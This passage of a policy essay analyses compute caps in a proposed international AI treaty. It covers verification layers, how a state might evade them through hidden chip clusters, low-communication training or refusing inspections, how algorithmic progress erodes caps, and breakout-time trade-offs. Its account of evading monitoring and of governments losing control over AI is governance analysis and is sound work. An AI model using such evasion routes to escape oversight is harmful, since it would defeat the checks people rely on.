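Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to cheat with a method called DiLoCo, which lets two machines train separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and they concluded that the limit withstood the attempt. But they tested only four chips, a very small number, and training methods that need less communication would narrow the gap. The limit also needs an exception for loading a model onto the chips, because loading briefly exceeds it.

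In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance, which they call layers. They consider the layers largely independent and think any one, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. These still need a lot of research. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these with relatively little preparation.

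These six layers are measurements, whereas the layers in the Iran deal were limits. All six could correctly confirm that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP even if 10^24 had become enough to train a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that checking a technical rule doesn't establish whether the rule serves its purpose. They also address the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a hidden cluster of 160 chips is outside their scope. Some of the six layers could fail together, since a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

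A state could defeat many of the checks at once by refusing inspections. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and marks which ones cause or worsen others. Refusing international verification makes it harder to track old and new chips and to trust the monitoring of either, and it can also make restrictions on research fail. Barnett rates a refusal as reversible, and it would at least be obvious, as Iran's expulsion of inspectors would have been.

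### Better algorithms weaken every compute cap

The caps can also weaken without any cheating. As training methods improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same number of chips and FLOPs. This weakens the caps on chips, cluster size and training compute all at once, even if inspectors measure everything correctly.

The disputed output of Iran's centrifuges was a milder problem of this kind, because the limit on uranium stayed effective whatever the output was. None of the compute caps stays effective regardless of algorithms in that way.

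Estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the yearly gain at a factor of about 1.6 if model size and the amount of data stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' abilities with their training compute and gets a central estimate of 6, with results ranging from 1 to 50.

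Higher estimates include more of the gains from recent training methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) puts its best guess at a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly developers matched earlier models with less compute. It found factors of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025 and expected about 20 for the following year.

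The next table applies some of these rates to a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty begins. It shows how long 16 H100s would need to train an equally capable model later.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 456 days | 285 days |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 243 days | 81 days |
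| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 122 days | 20 days |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 73 days | 7 days |
| 20 times | MIRI | 37 days | 2 days |

Governments could lower the caps to keep up, but not for long. To hold the time at 730 days with a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 H100s to less than one within about two and a half years. With a tenfold gain, they would have to do so within 15 months. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

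Progress in algorithms would weaken the caps and also make hidden sites harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10,000 H100s today will need only about 1,000 in two years. A site with 10,000 H100s is fairly easy to see from above, but one with 1,000 can look like a hospital.

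A yearly average also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery would reduce 730 days to 101 with little warning.

There is some evidence that a compute cap would itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. It estimated a gain of about 3,360 times over roughly a decade for runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but perhaps only 20 times for runs of 10^16 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, ability would eventually stop growing if training compute did.

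This may not help MIRI's draft much. The draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP is almost 80 times the compute of the larger of those two runs, so developers could get most of the gains that depend on scale without exceeding it. The finding also rests on experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation to 10^23 heroic. Epoch thinks much of the recent progress came from better training data, which may not depend on scale in the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also points out that researchers who could no longer run large experiments might get better at small ones.

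AI systems that do research could speed up the process without any new chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency gains, on which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a treaty would create, so 49 percent is probably too high for a world with caps.

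### Gains that a training cap misses

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, called pre-training, through post-training, such as rewarding it for correct answers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

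The omission has become more important. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch also judged that, on some tests, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that its index of the best models' abilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning.

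MIRI's draft counts post-training, so it would cover part of this gain, but it doesn't count computation after training ends. A reasoning model can often do better if it spends longer on a problem. The draft's list of methods used to create advanced models also excludes any that leave the model's weights unchanged, such as better prompts. An owner could therefore improve a model's results without adding to its training total.

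Limits on chips and cluster size partly cover this gap, because a model also needs chips to think for longer. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results needed a lot of computation, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. But running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model that needed 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, so 16 unregistered H100s could be enough to misuse it, though slowly.

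MIRI's draft lets people keep running existing models because MIRI considers none of them dangerous enough to matter. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing AI didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That is harder to say now that Epoch AI has found that people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex added very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI took this as a sign that AI was helping them.

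### The case for combining caps, and four objections

The argument for several compute caps can be set out in four steps:

1. Caps on chips, cluster size and training compute all slow the training of a dangerous model.
2. A cheat can get past one of them while another still holds.
3. The cap that holds leaves enough time for other governments to find out and respond.
4. That time is worth the cost of the extra cap.

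The first step is true of training but only partly true of gains after training. The second is true of someone who links small sites but whose chip purchases can be traced, but not of a state with a hidden data centre full of untracked chips. Whether the third is true depends on what governments can do in the time left. If an owner hides 160 H100s and inspectors find out halfway through the run, they have 36 days to stop it.

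MIRI's draft treaty would require a country to open a site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection, whereas Iran could take up to 24 days under its deal. But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Iran deal avoided a similar veto over restoring sanctions by letting a single permanent member of the Security Council restore them. The veto in MIRI's draft would make every cap harder to enforce, however many the treaty had.

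Critics can challenge the fourth step as costly and intrusive. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose trade secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They propose safeguards such as requiring several parties to approve any remote shutdown of chips. Scher and colleagues answer the worry about power by arguing that the current race is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That answer will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a real prospect. A more modest reply is that adding a measurement at facilities inspectors already visit should cost much less than extending inspections to thousands of smaller ones.

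More caps also mean more disputes. Governments could argue about whether two sites form one cluster, or whether a run counts as a new model or as further training of an old one. The draft authorizes its technical body to interpret the rules, and the head of that body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so this emergency power works only if Washington and Beijing agree that the danger is real.

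A third objection is that several caps could make governments overconfident. If all three readings were satisfactory, governments might conclude that nothing had changed, even if better algorithms had weakened all three caps. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly answers this objection. Inspectors would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so they could see whether models were becoming more capable for the same compute. But developers are allowed to use only approved methods in those runs, so inspectors wouldn't see a method that someone was keeping secret.

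The last objection is that negotiators would bargain the overlap away, as they partly did with Iran.

### Trading chips for more capable models

A September 2026 proposal would apply breakout time directly to an AI pause. It defines AI breakout time as how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the models a treaty allows to gravely dangerous ones, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. It aims for an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that the real time is at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong.

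Negotiators could reach this target with different combinations of model capability and chip count. In the proposal's example, allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with some number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing only a less capable model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, with twice as many. Ernest Moniz described the same flexibility with centrifuges and uranium.

Two treaties with the same breakout time can still fail differently. Suppose the more capable model with N chips gives a breakout time of 36 months, and the less capable model leaves twice as much work. The next table compares the two treaties, assuming that breakout time is the remaining work divided by the number of chips.

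| Terms | If everyone complies | If a cheat gets 10 × N chips | If someone releases a model halfway from the more capable one to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable model, N chips | 36 months | 3.6 months | 18 months |
| Less capable model, 2 × N chips | 36 months | 7.2 months | 9 months |
| Less capable model, N chips | 72 months | 7.2 months | 18 months |

The strictest terms give the most protection in every column, so each trade gives up some of the overlap. Allowing more chips leaves less time if someone releases a stronger model, and allowing a stronger model leaves less time if someone obtains more chips.

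If negotiators have to choose, allowing more chips in registered facilities is probably safer, because governments can reverse that concession. They could cut the power to half the chips after a leak, which would return the second treaty's nine months to 18. But they could not reliably withdraw a model. Destroying copies of models that turn out to be too capable is an option under the proposal, but Barnett points out that other states might be unable to confirm that every copy was gone. The largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on one portable drive.

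The simple division also makes the terms that allow a more capable model look better than they are. As the proposal stresses, better models help researchers build even better ones, so progress toward a dangerous model should be fastest near the end.

The biggest weakness is that nobody can calculate how much work remains, which engineers could do with uranium. The proposal allows for an error of up to a factor of three, but better algorithms would use up that margin in a year if efficiency tripled annually, and in under six months if it rose tenfold annually. The proposal therefore assumes that governments would also ban research into more efficient algorithms and adjust the limits if any leaked out.

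### Adding a limit of another kind

Another compute cap would weaken along with the rest as algorithms improved, but a limit on research could slow the improvement. The table compares such a limit with halving the permitted cluster to eight H100s, assuming that algorithms would improve threefold every year without the research limit and threefold every two years with it.

| Change to the treaty | Now | After two years | After four years |
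|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 days | 81 days | 9 days |
| Cluster limit of 8 H100s | 1,460 days | 162 days | 18 days |
| Research progresses half as fast | 730 days | 243 days | 81 days |

Halving the cluster limit doubles the time once, whereas the benefit of slowing research grows each year. This supports MIRI's decision to restrict research, provided the restriction works. The draft would ban or monitor work on more efficient general-purpose training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, but would not restrict applications such as medical diagnosis.

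To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. That smaller group is small enough to track, and a secret programme that hired many of them would be conspicuous. But a handful of people exploring a different approach on ordinary computers would be very hard to find. Barnett adds that tracking human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

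Controls on a model's weights address a different failure, in which thieves copy a dangerous model or its owner publishes it. By then, the caps on training have already failed to keep the model out of reach. Data centres can slow the theft of a model that takes up hundreds of gigabytes by limiting how fast information leaves the building. Such controls have to work from the beginning, because the release of a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, according to Barnett.

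Capability tests measure what a model can do, so they can catch a dangerous model that stays under a compute cap because of a better algorithm. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using training compute to decide which models to test and updating the threshold as methods improve. MIRI's draft also lets inspectors pause a training run if the model shows worrying abilities partway through.

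Tests can also miss dangers, because an ability can appear suddenly as training compute grows. According to the same article, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 were almost useless at arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. A test just below that level would have missed the ability. Inspectors can test only the models they know about, so a developer with a hidden cluster would escape both the tests and the caps.
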